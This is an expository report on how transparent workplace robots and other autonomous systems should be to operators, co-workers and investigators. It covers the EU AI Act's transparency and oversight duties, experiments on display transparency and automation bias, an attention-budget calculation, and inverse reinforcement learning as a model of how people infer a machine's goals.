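Article 13 requires the company that puts the system on the market (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits, foreseeable risks, measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

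Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it understand its "relevant capacities and limitations," detect anomalies, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties of deployers, who must follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer who uses a high-risk system at work must also notify the affected workers and their representatives.

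The operator gets the most from these articles, and the investigator gets a log. The co-worker gets a notice that the system is in use, but the notice need not explain how to tell when the system is about to move. The duty to keep logs covers only logs that the deployer controls. If the supplier stores them on its own servers, the employer should secure access by contract before an accident happens. IAPP finds that companies often have retention policies but cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its records.

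*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides work between provider and deployer, arguing that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a warning in the manual will do little to prevent over-reliance by an operator who has too many robots to watch and gets complaints whenever one stands idle.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

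- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain tools for managing workers
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

If a type of system is on the market before the rules start to apply to it, they will cover it only after a significant change to its design. This exemption includes new units of the same unchanged type, so a private hospital could buy a robot in 2029 to which the three articles do not apply. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

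Articles 13, 14 and 26 will not govern the safety AI in warehouse robots, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the section containing Articles 13 and 14, along with several other articles, but need not reflect Article 26. The amended Act's general duty to support staff's AI literacy does not apply to high-risk machinery AI either, and even where it applies, employers do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. General workplace safety law still requires employers to inform and train staff about risks.

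The robot in the aisle may contain both kinds of software. A camera system that detects people and stops the robot is a safety component. A planner that holds the robot to improve traffic flow is probably not one, because the new rules exclude systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. If the hold puzzles the worker, the law on high-risk AI may not cover it.

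Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection to the change. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to react to a person. The driver brakes in time, but without a record, no one can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They fear that the new machinery rules will be weaker than the ones they replace, and that workers will have to wait until 2028 to find out whether they are.

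Their worry about delay is justified, but the missing record may be the easiest part to fix. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include automatic logging and the provider's duty to keep logs, though it is less certain that a driver or safety representative will be able to see them. Technical standards could eventually add some detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. For now, an employer who wants logs, operating limits and access for safety representatives should ask for them in the purchase contract.

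### When someone later needs more

Dividing information by role is risky because the person who draws up the table has to foresee every decision. Someone drawing one up for the Boeing 737 MAX could have assumed that MCAS would work as intended, concluded that pilots had no decisions to make about it, and left it out of their training, and the table would still have looked complete. Jobs also change during an emergency. A co-worker who finds a patient trapped behind a hospital robot needs to know how to move the robot.

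Layered access is meant to deal with this by showing each person a short default suited to the role and letting them ask for more detail. *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, by Winikoff, describes how a system with many parts could provide such access. In his example, an investigator asks a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The answer is that another car was close behind and no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks about the second reason and, after further questions, learns that the image software had not classified the pedestrian as human, because the packages the pedestrian was carrying were in the way.

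For this to work, each component needs its own "black box", which records what it did and on what basis, and its own program to turn that record into explanations. A single interface passes questions to the right component and combines the answers. It also keeps a model of what the user already knows, so that it can leave that information out of the explanations.

In the warehouse, the first layer might be the lamp that means "may move". A worker who asked why the lamp was on would learn that the robot was waiting at a crossing. A technician could go on to the sensor readings, and an investigator to the full log. Nobody would have to decide in advance to keep the sensor readings from the worker.

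Winikoff offers a design and a list of research problems, so it is not yet clear that people at work would use such a system well. They would have to know that there is something to ask, and most of the pilots who could not leave the approach mode had no reason to think there was. The software's model of the user can also be wrong. If it incorrectly records that a new employee knows what an amber lamp means, the software will leave out the explanation she needs.

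Detail on request also depends on what the machine has recorded. To answer a question such as "why didn't it go round?", the machine may need to have stored the options it rejected, or to work them out again later. Recording everything takes a lot of storage, and Winikoff leaves open how designers should choose what to keep. An employer can at least choose how long to keep the logs, which matters because an injury claim may arrive after a year, when logs kept for only six months would be gone.

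The explanations may be false. Gavriilidis and colleagues trained a simple model to imitate the control software of an unmanned boat, then generated explanations from the imitation. The model correctly identified which of six behaviours the boat was carrying out about 90 per cent of the time in simulation, and 99 per cent of the time in a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston. Yet in one of four illustrated scenes from a simulated mission, the software gave a false explanation. The boat had already started its survey, but a progress value had misled the model. The percentages measure only how often the model named the right behaviour, and a model can do that while giving the wrong reason. People who ask for more detail should be able to tell recorded facts from a model's reconstruction.

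Layered access therefore answers the objection well for technicians, managers, investigators and inspectors, who have time and usually know that something needs explaining. It works much less well for a co-worker who has only three seconds. Her training or the machine's default signal has to cover anything that could injure her and anything the machine can do without a command, even if she is unlikely to need the information.

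The log should also keep what each person was shown. Winikoff mentions that a liability case might need the explanations already given to a user. Without this record, an investigator could establish why the robot moved but not what colour the lamp was when the worker set off.

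## Setting how much live information an operator gets

An operator who supervises one robot can read everything it reports, but an operator who supervises twelve has to ignore the other eleven for a few seconds to read one robot's message. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of each robot's state and reasoning the operator sees, and when.

### Three levels of transparency

Many designers start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It sorts what a machine agent can display into three levels. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe these as the agent's goals, intentions and proposed actions, then the reasoning behind them, then the projected outcomes and their uncertainty.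 For the robot in the aisle, the operator's screen might read:

| Level | Content | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aims and actions | "Robot 7 taking rack to packing. Stopped in aisle 4." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "Waiting because Robot 3 has priority at the crossing." |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Should move in 20 seconds. Could take a minute if Robot 3 is late." |

These levels are unrelated to the five in the IEEE standard. They are usually cumulative, so a level 3 display also includes the information from levels 1 and 2. An operator deciding whether to send someone to aisle 4 might need only the third message, but experiments that add each level to the previous ones cannot show how well that message would work alone.

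Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, examined attempts to validate the model and thought it was too early to accept it. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single display, and the effects on workload and situation awareness were weak or inconsistent. A buyer therefore can't infer much about what will be on the screen from a supplier's promise of "level 3 transparency", and should ask to see the messages.

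### What the experiments have found

Starting from 1,714 search results, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent displays in safety-critical work. About half were military. The results depended on what participants had to do:

| Task | Experiments | Workload | Performance |
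|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | No change | Mostly more accurate; speed varied |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly lower, with one rise | Mostly better |
| Monitor only | 6 | One rise, one fall, otherwise little effect | Hardly measured |

The case for transparency is strongest in the first two rows, where participants had a decision to make or a job to take over. Participants who only monitored had no task that used the information, so researchers had little performance to measure. They showed some signs of understanding the situation better, but other monitoring experiments found no effect.

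Workload rose in only two of the 17 studies, and neither is clear evidence of overload. In the first, participants watched an autonomous member of an infantry squad, and their gaze rested longer on a display that included its motives, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. This suggests they were processing more information, although another eye-tracking study found no such change. In the second, participants supervised a simple robot on a track and rated their workload higher when the robot gave more information. The rise was mainly in "physical" workload, which is odd for a supervision task. The researchers thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

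The choice of participants is a bigger weakness. Twelve of the studies used students or other lay people. Four used people the review classes as subject-matter experts, but these were car drivers in two studies, nuclear operators in one and airline pilots in the other. Experienced operators may get less from an explanation because they already know most of it, or more because they can tell which part matters.

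Awareness is also hard to measure. One study tested what participants knew about the situation and had them rate their own awareness in a questionnaire. Transparency improved the test scores but not the ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

Later analyses that pool the evidence have reached different results. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. But Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, and the two analyses may have pooled different studies and measures. *Testing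 and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls the evidence promising but incomplete, since some displays increase mental demands and effects differ between tasks.

Looking at what the failed displays had in common is more useful than averaging the results, because an employer could not choose a screen from an average.

### When the operator has other things to watch

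*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The first two dealt with the small automatic devices spread around a plant, such as interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions, and controllers. The more transparent displays showed what each device was doing, partly by drawing its activity next to the component. Some crews also heard spoken messages.

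This helped operators respond faster to upsets, notice more process deviations and achieve more of their goals, and they found the task less complex. They rated their own awareness higher only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. This is some evidence that giving reasons helps, though it rests on self-ratings.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant while the operators monitored it and stood ready to intervene. Without transparency, they had to work out what was happening from the ordinary plant readings. Transparency added two displays showing the current step, any alerts, the list of actions and the agent's past and present activity. The displays made no difference to workload, awareness or goal achievement. Operators who had them noticed fewer process deviations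 and checked system information less often.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The experiment cannot prove this, because the third study differed from the first two in both the type of automation and the displays. The first two also included some dedicated displays for controllers. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents.

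The result gives warehouses a reason to show each robot's state on the map the operator already uses, and to be wary of adding a second window that lists everything the fleet software is doing. The crews rated their workload the same even though they were missing more, so a manager who only asked whether they felt overloaded would not have found the problem.

A more recent experiment with professionals produced results less favourable to transparency. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four jobs at once on a simple cockpit simulation: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and manage fuel tanks. A program could take over a job when it calculated that the workload was too high. In some sessions the screen showed the program's state and reasons, and in others it showed much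 less. The researchers also varied whether the program took over by itself or the aviator had to agree first.

The transparent displays raised the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring. The aviators understood and anticipated the situation better without these displays. They did best when the screen showed little and they could decide whether to hand over a job. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend a sparse display by default, with explanations on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

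The participants averaged about 2,590 flight hours, so inexperience does not explain the result. But the simulation was much simpler than a real cockpit, and the study tested only one design of transparent display. As in the third nuclear experiment, the operators already had a demanding job, and the information about the automation was one more thing to watch. Transparency seems to work better when it concerns the decision the operator is making at that moment.

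### Agreeing with a machine that is wrong

An operator may also read all the information and still accept a bad recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, studied this with 131 students, who each chose between two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. To pick the better vehicle, students had to compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover each vehicle, taking into account how much each factor mattered for the mission and conditions such as rain along the route.

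A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half of the missions, participants saw only how the program had weighted the three factors. In the other half, they also saw bar charts showing how it had calculated each score and which conditions it had taken into account.

| Measure | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85–87% | 91% |
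| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In 100 missions, the program gave 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones. Participants rejected about ten of the correct recommendations with the less transparent display and about seven with the more transparent one. They accepted about seven of the wrong recommendations with either display. Transparency improved their decisions overall but did not make them noticeably better at catching the program's mistakes.

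The more transparent display did contain what participants needed to catch the program's mistakes. If the program had overlooked rain on a route, for example, its chart lacked the rain symbol, and anyone who compared the chart with the map could see the omission. The program sometimes made such an error and still recommended the right vehicle, so a missing symbol did not prove that the advice was bad. Participants would have had to check the advice themselves, but the fuller display made them more inclined to agree with it.

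About half of the participants also saw how confident the program was in each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. This information made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time or workload. Participants were more sceptical when confidence was lower, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected more of the wrong advice (74 per cent, against 64 per cent when confidence was higher), but also more of the correct advice.

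Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from live confidence estimates when students steered a ship to avoid a collision. However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft were less likely to rely too heavily on the system when they could see its confidence. But those pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

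More transparency has often failed to help people catch wrong advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that used much the same vehicle task. Greater transparency led participants to accept more correct advice and to agree more overall, but not to reject more wrong advice. Some studies in the 2022 review did find that it made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but in an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, participants with more transparency were worse at telling correct advice from wrong.

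*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a similar problem outside vehicle control. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Showing them the model's workings could make its large errors harder to notice, possibly because they had too much to take in.

A machine's good record can make people more likely to accept its bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people a machine adviser that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. People using the less reliable one tended to reject good advice, and more transparency removed this tendency. Those using the more reliable one tended to accept bad advice, and transparency did not help. They may have checked the advice less because it was usually right. If so, a fuller explanation would do little good, since they would not read it closely.

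Whether this matters depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Suppose the fleet software proposes restarting a robot and the operator has to approve. If she rejects a good proposal, the robot stands still for another minute, but if she approves a bad one, it may hit somebody. A display that explains the proposal would probably save some of those minutes, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to prevent a collision. Requiring her to look at the live camera picture before approving might do more to prevent one, because the picture is evidence independent of the software's reasoning. The robot should also be unable to restart while its safety sensors detect a person, even if the operator approves.

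### An attention budget

Before choosing messages, an employer can work out how much of the operator's time they will take. The calculation is:

minutes per hour = robots × messages per robot per hour × seconds per message ÷ 60

Suppose 12 robots each send 10 messages an hour, and the operator needs 15 seconds to read each one, decide whether to act and return to what she was doing. The 120 messages take up 30 minutes of every hour. If each robot sent three messages an hour instead, the 36 messages would take 9 minutes.

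These figures do not include any work that results from the messages. If the operator also intervenes four times an hour, for three minutes each time, she needs another 12 minutes. The total is then 42 minutes with the longer set of messages and 21 with the shorter.

Messages also have to wait for one another. If they arrive at random, each takes *S* seconds and together they fill a fraction *ρ* of the operator's time, queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on a new one:

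average wait = *ρS* ÷ 2(1 − *ρ*)

| Messages per robot per hour | Minutes per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.3 seconds |
| 10 | 30 | 7.5 seconds |
| 15 | 45 | 22.5 seconds |

Going from 10 messages an hour to 15 increases the work by half but triples the wait. At 20, the messages would fill the whole hour and the queue would keep growing. These waits are for an operator who only handles messages, so real ones would be longer.

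Stops in a warehouse are also rarely random. If a blocked crossing halts six robots at once and each sends a message, the operator takes 75 seconds to reach the last one. The software could instead send one message that six robots are waiting at crossing B, and this would take the operator 15 seconds. An employer should therefore do this calculation for the worst few minutes of a shift as well as for an average hour.

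The 15 seconds is an assumption, and the actual time will differ between people. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, found that people's gaze patterns varied with both the person and the scene as they watched video of two robots working at once. An employer can time several operators on real messages and use a figure that suits the slower ones.

If the total is too high, the employer can cut the messages, give each operator fewer robots or let the machines do more by themselves. Cutting messages is usually the cheapest first step. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled studies of systems that shift tasks between people and machines as conditions change, and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance. But *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that more automation tends to reduce situation awareness and to make people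 slower or less able to recover when it fails.

### Choosing what to show, what interrupts and what waits

To get from ten messages to three, the employer sorts them by what the operator would do about each. For the invented warehouse, the result might look like this:

| Message | Per robot per hour | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Task started or finished | 4 | Available on request |
| Short hold for traffic | 3 | Colour on the map |
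| Hold longer than a minute | 1 | Interrupts |
| Stopped at an unidentified obstacle | 1 | Interrupts |
| Detour that needs approval | 1 | Interrupts, with reasons |

The operator always needs to see each robot's position on the screen and whether it is moving, holding or broken down. If a hold has an expected end, the screen can show that next to the robot too. Even this much information takes attention, since a three-second glance at the map every minute adds 3 minutes an hour, raising the total from 9 minutes to 12.

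Some functions can work without any display. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car without showing the driver how. They contrast it with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing also meant to run unseen. Early in the design, Boeing considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure indicator for a related system. Operators may need a clear failure signal even for functions that normally run without their help.

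A message should interrupt only if the operator has to act soon and would not otherwise notice in time. Even three interruptions an hour from each of 12 robots add up to one every 100 seconds, so after a few weeks it is worth reviewing which messages interrupt. If operators nearly always dismiss a type of message without acting, it can probably appear on the map instead, but someone should first check whether the rare cases where they did act were dangerous.

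An interruption can reach an operator by touch instead of taking up space on the screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground and aerial vehicles for hazards with visual signals, touch signals or both. Touch signals alone improved awareness without increasing workload. A vibrating wristband is therefore worth trying for the most urgent messages, but the study was small and participants rated their own awareness, so the improvement may partly reflect how aware they felt.

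A display can show routine explanations, past routes and sensor details only when the operator asks for them. This keeps the screen clear, but operators may not ask when they should. In the two newer experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, students could choose the fuller display for each mission. The 73 students in the first experiment chose it on 39 per cent of missions, and the 88 in the second on 43 per cent. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Having the choice did not make students' decisions more accurate.

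In the first of these experiments, people chose the fuller display more often for missions they found difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Losing a few dollars is very different from injuring somebody, so operators might behave differently when the risks are real. Still, an employer should not count on them to ask for information just because the stakes are high. Any information that could prevent an injury should appear without a request.

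How prominently the display shows a robot's reasons should depend on what the operator has to decide. For a short traffic hold, "waiting for Robot 3" can stay behind a click, because the operator will leave the robot alone anyway. When the software proposes a detour, she has to accept or reject it, so the reason and the expected path should appear with the proposal.

Training can replace some on-screen explanation. If operators already know that robots give way at crossings in a fixed order, the screen does not have to repeat it 36 times an hour. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand which factors a ship's collision-avoidance aid considered, including whether a turn complied with the rules of navigation. These students followed the aid's advice more than students in an earlier study had, and steered more safely. The aid in the earlier study had not taken those rules into account,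 so some of the improvement may have come from better advice.

The final set of messages needs a trial before it goes live. Managers can set up harmless problems in a simulation or a closed aisle, such as a robot heading for the wrong bay or a proposed detour through a blocked passage, and count how many the operators catch with each version of the display. At least one problem should be something the software does not report, such as a pallet sticking out of a rack. The nuclear crews with the extra displays missed more of what was happening in the plant, and a trial that only counted responses to messages would not detect that.

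## What can be inferred from watching a machine, and what cannot

A co-worker in the aisle has no operator's screen, so she mostly has to judge what the robot is doing from its movements. People interpret one another the same way. If a colleague walks the long way round a puddle every morning, anyone watching will conclude that she minds wet shoes more than the extra walk. They infer this by asking what preferences would make the detour sensible.

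Computer scientists call the formal version of this *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can under a *reward function*, a rule that gives points for some outcomes and deducts them for others. In the inverse problem, an observer sees only the actions and works out which reward function would make them sensible. Engineers use the method to train machines on human examples, and psychologists use it to model how people understand one another.

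### Reasoning backwards from actions

Several reward functions usually fit what an observer has seen, so she needs a way to weigh them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

*P*(*R* | *j*) = *P*(*j* | *R*) *P*(*R*) ÷ Σ *P*(*j* | *R′*) *P*(*R′*)

- *R* is one candidate reward function, such as "a patch of mud is as bad as three extra steps".
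- *j* is the observed behaviour, a list of the situations the robot was in and what it did in each.
- *P*(*R*) is how probable the observer thought *R* was before watching.
- *P*(*j* | *R*) is the probability that a robot with reward function *R* would behave in this way.
- Σ adds up the same product for every candidate *R′*, so that the final probabilities total 1.
- *P*(*R* | *j*) is how probable *R* is after watching.

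To get *P*(*j* | *R*), the observer multiplies together the probabilities of the robot's individual actions. The usual assumption is that better actions are more likely, but that the robot does not always take the best one:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) ÷ *λ*) ÷ Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a′*) ÷ *λ*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and exp is the exponential function. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action *a* and then acts as well as possible. The sum covers every action *a′* available to the robot. The positive number *λ* sets how erratic the robot is. When *λ* is close to zero, the robot almost always takes the best action, and when *λ* is very large, it acts almost at random.

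### A robot, some mud and a detour

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that sometimes has to choose between crossing mud and going around it. In a simplified version, the robot's reward falls by 1 for each step and by a further *m* for crossing a patch of mud. A worker in the yard wants to know *m*.

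A worker sees a robot take 2 extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. If the robot counts crossing a patch as *m* extra steps and always takes the route with the lowest total, *m* must be at least 2. Elsewhere, it crosses a patch that it could have avoided with 4 extra steps, so *m* is at most 4. Now it approaches a third patch, where the detour takes 3 extra steps and she is standing on the detour. She can't tell from what she has seen whether the robot will cross the mud, as it would if *m* were 2.5, or come towards her, as it would if *m* were 3.5.

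The formula gives the same answer when the robot is a little erratic. Suppose she considers four values of *m*, all equally probable at first, sets *λ* to 1 and treats each route as a single choice:

| *m* | Chance of taking the 2-step detour | Chance of crossing to save 4 steps | Probability after seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 95% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 62% | 82% | 33% |
| 3.5 | 82% | 62% | 33% |
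| 5 | 95% | 27% | 17% |

The extreme values have become less likely, but 2.5 and 3.5 are as likely as each other. Averaged over all four values, the chance that the robot takes the 3-step detour is exactly 50 per cent.

Taking the average value of *m* does not help her either. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir that the average of the remaining reward functions is a good estimate because acting on it minimizes expected loss. That suits an engineer who wants a second robot to do the same job. Here the average is 3, which makes both routes equally good, so the second robot could take either, but the worker needs to know which route the first robot will take.

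### Why more watching may not settle it

Seeing the same two scenes again does not help the worker choose between 2.5 and 3.5, and she would learn more from a single 3-step detour. After ten views of each scene, the values 1 and 5 would have a combined probability of about one in a thousand, but 2.5 and 3.5 would still be equally likely. If she had begun by thinking 3.5 twice as likely as 2.5, she would still think so, because evidence changes the odds between two explanations only when they predict it with different probabilities, and these two fit the pair of scenes equally well.

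Some differences never show up in the robot's choices. If every penalty doubled, the robot would take the same routes, which is harmless because the worker's predictions would also stay the same. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, under the usual model, choices depend only on the average reward, and this creates a more troublesome case. Suppose mud carries a penalty of 3 every time. Or suppose it carries no penalty 99 times in 100, but on the hundredth the robot sinks in and the penalty is 300. The average is 3 in both cases, so the robot takes the same routes. A worker following it with a loaded cart needs to know about the risk of sinking but can't infer it from those routes.

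The calculation also assumes that the observer knows everything about the robot's situation except its costs. In a real yard, the robot may have crossed the second patch because its camera did not detect the mud, in which case *m* could be far above 4. Or a programmer may have written a rule that the robot never goes more than three steps out of its way, with no cost for mud. Both explanations fit what the worker saw, and a robot following the rule will take the 3-step detour.

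Routine work has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it seldom includes situations where two policies differ. Suppose one warehouse robot brakes for anything in its path and another brakes only for things that move. On an ordinary shift everyone in the aisle is walking, so the two robots behave identically. But if someone kneels to tape up a box and keeps still, only the first robot brakes.

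A worker who has passed her robot 300 times without trouble can infer that fewer than one pass in 100 probably goes wrong, because at a rate of one in 100, a run of 300 good passes would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. This inference applies only to passes like the ones she has made, so if nobody was kneeling during them, she has no evidence about how the robot behaves near someone who is.

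Lee and colleagues tested how well 216 people could predict a robot's behaviour in situations they had not seen. Each person watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three simple games. Participants knew which features affected the robot's score, but not by how much, and had to predict its best path in new layouts. The researchers rated a layout as hard if few of the reward functions a viewer might still think possible would produce the right path. Participants got 86 per cent of the easy layouts right, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones.

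Their confidence also fell as the layouts got harder, so they had some idea of when they were guessing, but the link was only moderate. The researchers had also chosen the demonstrations to be informative and let people replay them. Staff who see only what the robot happens to do that week would probably do worse.

### Copying what the machine did last time

Working out what a machine minimises takes effort, and people often skip it. Instead, they expect the machine to do what it did in a similar situation. The engineering equivalent is *imitation learning*, in which a program maps situations directly to actions without representing a goal.

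The two methods differ in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the robot meets two patches of mud on the direct route and the way round takes 3 extra steps. A worker who has inferred that the robot treats each patch as at least as bad as 2 extra steps knows that two patches are at least as bad as 4, so the robot should go round. A worker who copies has never seen two patches and has to decide which earlier scene is most similar. However, copying works well for rules whose purpose nobody could guess. If the installer programmed the robots to pause at a painted line, a worker only needs to remember that they pause there.

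Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied which method people use to predict a program's actions. They gave each of 147 people one of two programs to study. One chose whether to give each of two drugs to simulated HIV patients, using six blood measurements. The other moved around a grid of coloured squares worth different numbers of points. Participants looked at examples of the program's actions, predicted nine more and then described how they had made their predictions.

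| | Simulated treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described copying | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring a goal | One person | 27% |
| Correct predictions | 33–45% | 37–38% |
| Correct if guessing at random | 25% | 20% |

In the grid, the 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66 per cent of their predictions right, against 27 per cent for the 11 who described copying. The evidence for inference is weaker than this gap suggests, because most participants' descriptions were too vague to classify, and people who had understood the grid may also have been better at explaining themselves. When the researchers had computers do the same job, inference was more accurate in the grid, but copying did at least as well in the treatment task.

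Lage and colleagues suggest that people copied more in the treatment task because it was less familiar. If so, new staff will probably begin by copying and start to reason about goals only once they know the work. Copying and reasoning about goals both depend on noticing the right features. Some participants thought the program in the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the researchers had told them it relied only on colour. Warehouse staff can make the same kind of mistake about a robot.

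### Aims that observers supply themselves

People watching a machine also bring their own view of what the task is for. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked nine people to think aloud while watching videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake with holes in it. The observers talked about the program's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. One goal they inferred was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but the reward function contained nothing about safety.

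In the standard version of this game, the program earns its only point at the exit, and a fall ends the attempt, so a program that only collects points learns to avoid the holes. Anyone who mistakes this for a concern for safety will predict its route correctly until it meets a danger that does not affect its score. A warehouse robot rewarded only for fast deliveries might steer round people because a collision would delay it, yet pass a few centimetres from their heels because a near miss would not.

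The set-up probably encouraged people to treat the program as a person, because the game showed a human-like figure and one question asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". Hilpert and colleagues therefore changed the pictures and the wording for a second study with 34 people. These participants watched a cleaning robot find its way round a room and a robot arm push a box of medicine across a table, each at an early, middle and late stage of learning. They gave 816 written answers about goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, from which the researchers took 1,105 separate statements.

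This time, the researchers had told everyone how the rewards worked. Some participants still attributed a safety aim to the arm, such as to "safely place it across the table for the patient". The arm's rewards depended only on how close the box was to the target and whether it arrived.

Observers were good at judging each robot's progress. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as faster later, which matched the robots' scores. They were less reliable about how the robots worked. One participant thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, but its program kept a table of scores for each move from each square. Participants explicitly mentioned machine learning in only eight cases. Because the questionnaire named goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, it can't show that people would use those categories unprompted, though the nine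 people in the first study had largely done so.

Staff may notice that an updated robot moves more smoothly but be wrong about why. They might attribute this to greater care around people when the update only shortened its routes.

### Telling ability from intention

A robot may go round mud because it is set to avoid mud, or because its wheels can't grip in it. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied whether people can distinguish what a robot is able to do from what it is set to pursue. They paired each of 400 people with one of four simulated drones. Each drone was either highly capable or much less capable, and either took risks or avoided them. Half the participants believed that another person would choose where the drone flew.

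Over five search missions, participants saw two possible locations with different weather and different numbers of targets. They predicted where the drone would go and whether it would succeed, then either let it choose or gave up points to take over. At the end of the survey, they picked the description that best fitted their drone, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

| Drone | Right when paired with a "robot" | Right when paired with a "person" |
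|---|---|---|
| Capable, takes risks | 65% | 75% |
| Capable, cautious | 58% | 73% |
| Less capable, takes risks | 70% | 65% |
| Less capable, cautious | 53% | 25% |

People mostly judged the drones correctly after only a few missions. They misjudged the less capable, cautious drone most. In the group that believed a person was choosing, more than half described it as highly capable. Xie and colleagues suggest that it picked the easier missions and so succeeded more often than a bolder drone of the same ability.

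The less capable drone succeeded in 66 per cent of missions in clear weather and in none in rain or thunderstorms. If it flew only in clear weather, it would have about a one in eight chance of completing five missions in a row, which could convince an observer that it was reliable. The observer would learn far more from one flight in the rain, but a cautious drone seldom makes one. Similarly, if a hospital robot always waits for an empty corridor, staff can't learn from its spotless record how it behaves in a crowded one.

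Participants then judged the same drone on two new jobs, mapping and fire-fighting, without seeing the results. Their estimates of its ability changed less for mapping, which depended on the same skill in bad weather, while their estimates of its risk tolerance changed less for fire-fighting, which involved a similar gamble. The differences were small, but they suggest that people carry the two judgements over to new jobs separately.

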